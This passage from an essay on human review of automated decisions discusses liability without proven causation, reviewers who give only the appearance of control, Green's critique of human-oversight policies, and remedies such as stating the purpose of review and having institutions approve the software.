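Courts can also make someone pay without working out exactly who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had been exposed by several employers, and doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had made them ill. The courts held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long the worker had been exposed there. A 2006 law then let workers claim the full amount from one employer, which could recover shares from the others. Years of exposure are a natural basis for dividing damages between employers,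 but there is no comparable measure for a software designer, a manager and a reviewer. The 2006 rule would work better for automated decisions, because the patient could claim everything from the insurer, which could then seek shares from its contractors.

### A human who serves no purpose

A reviewer can fail every row of the first table and still be useful to an institution, because people assume that a human who handles a decision has some say in it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish having a human in the loop from appearing to have one. Either can occur without the other. Sometimes people secretly do work that looks automated, as when users of a social network blame an algorithm for what human moderators decided.

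The opposite case, which they call "skeuomorphic humanity", matters more for oversight. A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function and become an ornament, like the shutter click on a phone camera. They describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper, not on her phone. Because she is talking to a person, the driver thinks a good argument might succeed, so she wastes effort on a clerk who has no power to make an exception. The public also finds it harder to debate whether to automate vehicle registration when people still appear to be doing the work.

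Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a human face can be worth having even when a machine decides. For example, many people would want a person to tell them they are dying. The main problem in the clerk's case is therefore the false impression, not her lack of power. If she said at once that she could explain the rule but not waive it, and told the driver who could waive it, she would honestly serve the purpose of justification.

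Green makes a similar complaint about whole institutions. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three kinds of policy help governments adopt faulty systems by promising a safeguard that usually doesn't work. An agency can praise its software for being better than people, then answer critics by pointing to the people who supervise it. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but also described it as a "second opinion".

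He finds the same contradiction in the *Loomis* judgment. The court thought risk scores could improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

When an automated system fails, the person supervising it can take the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face match that was clearly wrong. The police chief estimated that the software was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined.

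The law can reward this pretence. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have given companies an incentive to say only that their systems had a human in the loop.

Green adds that even effective reviewers would make unjust systems look more legitimate, since police facial recognition is harder to oppose once someone reliably catches its mistakes. This is a good point about objections unrelated to accuracy, such as those to constant surveillance. But for someone who objected to the false arrests, a reviewer who prevents them removes a real reason to oppose the system. Green's evidence, from 2022 or earlier, is also mostly about whether people can correct errors and balance a score against other factors. Much less of it concerns whether they can listen to a driver and answer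 him.

### Stating the purpose and dividing the work

One remedy is to state the purpose of review in the rule. If SB 947 required the reviewer to ask the driver about the braking and find out whether it was his fault, a reviewer who only recounted the log would violate it. The rule should also say what evidence the employer must keep and which purpose gives way when two conflict. For example, it could require a hearing before every dismissal but allow an immediate suspension on full pay if someone is in danger. Legislators who can't agree on such wording could at least require evidence for whatever purposes an employer claims. The employer then couldn't defend a reviewer who never listens by saying that she catches errors, without evidence that she does.

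Another remedy is to give different purposes to different people, as the benefits office could by dividing its 1,000 hours this way:

- An investigator spends 400 hours on the 200 most doubtful cases.
- A caseworker spends 500 hours talking to up to 1,000 claimants who ask to be heard, for half an hour each.
- An auditor spends 100 hours deciding 50 randomly chosen cases afresh.

A minister or committee with the authority adopts the rule for deciding the remaining cases, and the director is accountable for the software.

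Letting claimants ask for a hearing helps with equity, because the woman who covered the shifts knows she has something to say even though the software's output shows no uncertainty about her case. But this works only for people who know they can ask. About 8,750 people would get no individual review, which European law would allow only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The audit would also be slow to produce results, because with an error rate of 5% it would find two or three mistakes a year, too few to estimate the rate well.

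The caseworker would be in the same position as the registration clerk if she could not directly contact someone who can restore payments. The office should also record what happens to the points she passes on.

### Moving oversight to the institution

Green would shift the main burden from individual reviewers to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For other uses, if the agency judged that the decision required a lot of discretion and the software was untrustworthy, humans would decide alone. If the decision required little discretion and the software was trustworthy, the software could do most of the work. In mixed cases, humans would decide by default, and the software could assist only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

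The agency would also have to show that the proposed oversight works, by testing it first on members of the public and then on the officials who would use the software. It would keep monitoring those officials afterwards. The public, or a body that answers to it, would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Green's model for a city is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting.

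This proposal is strong on error correction, because the agency can no longer assume that its reviewers help, and on accountability, because the leaders who chose the software have to defend that choice. It could also support authorship if the council learns from the report which priorities the software would apply.

Green's proposal does less for the people in particular cases. People who vote in January can't hear a claimant whose case comes up in April. Green would leave decisions that require a lot of discretion mainly to humans, which would protect mercy in sentencing. But applying an earnings limit seems to require hardly any discretion until someone exceeds it by covering a colleague's shifts. His requirement that oversight improve outcomes could also lead an agency to cut the job of a caseworker who is there to listen, if it measured outcomes by accuracy. The agency should instead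 have to show that each reviewer serves the purpose it says she serves.

Public approval can also become a rubber stamp. Councillors who approve an eighty-page report without reading it haven't adopted the priorities built into the software, any more than Ian Celantano adopted the sentence about interest in Joseph Pintarich's letter. Before the vote, someone at the public meeting could ask them whom the software would rank first for housing, the baby or the man with the weak heart, and why.
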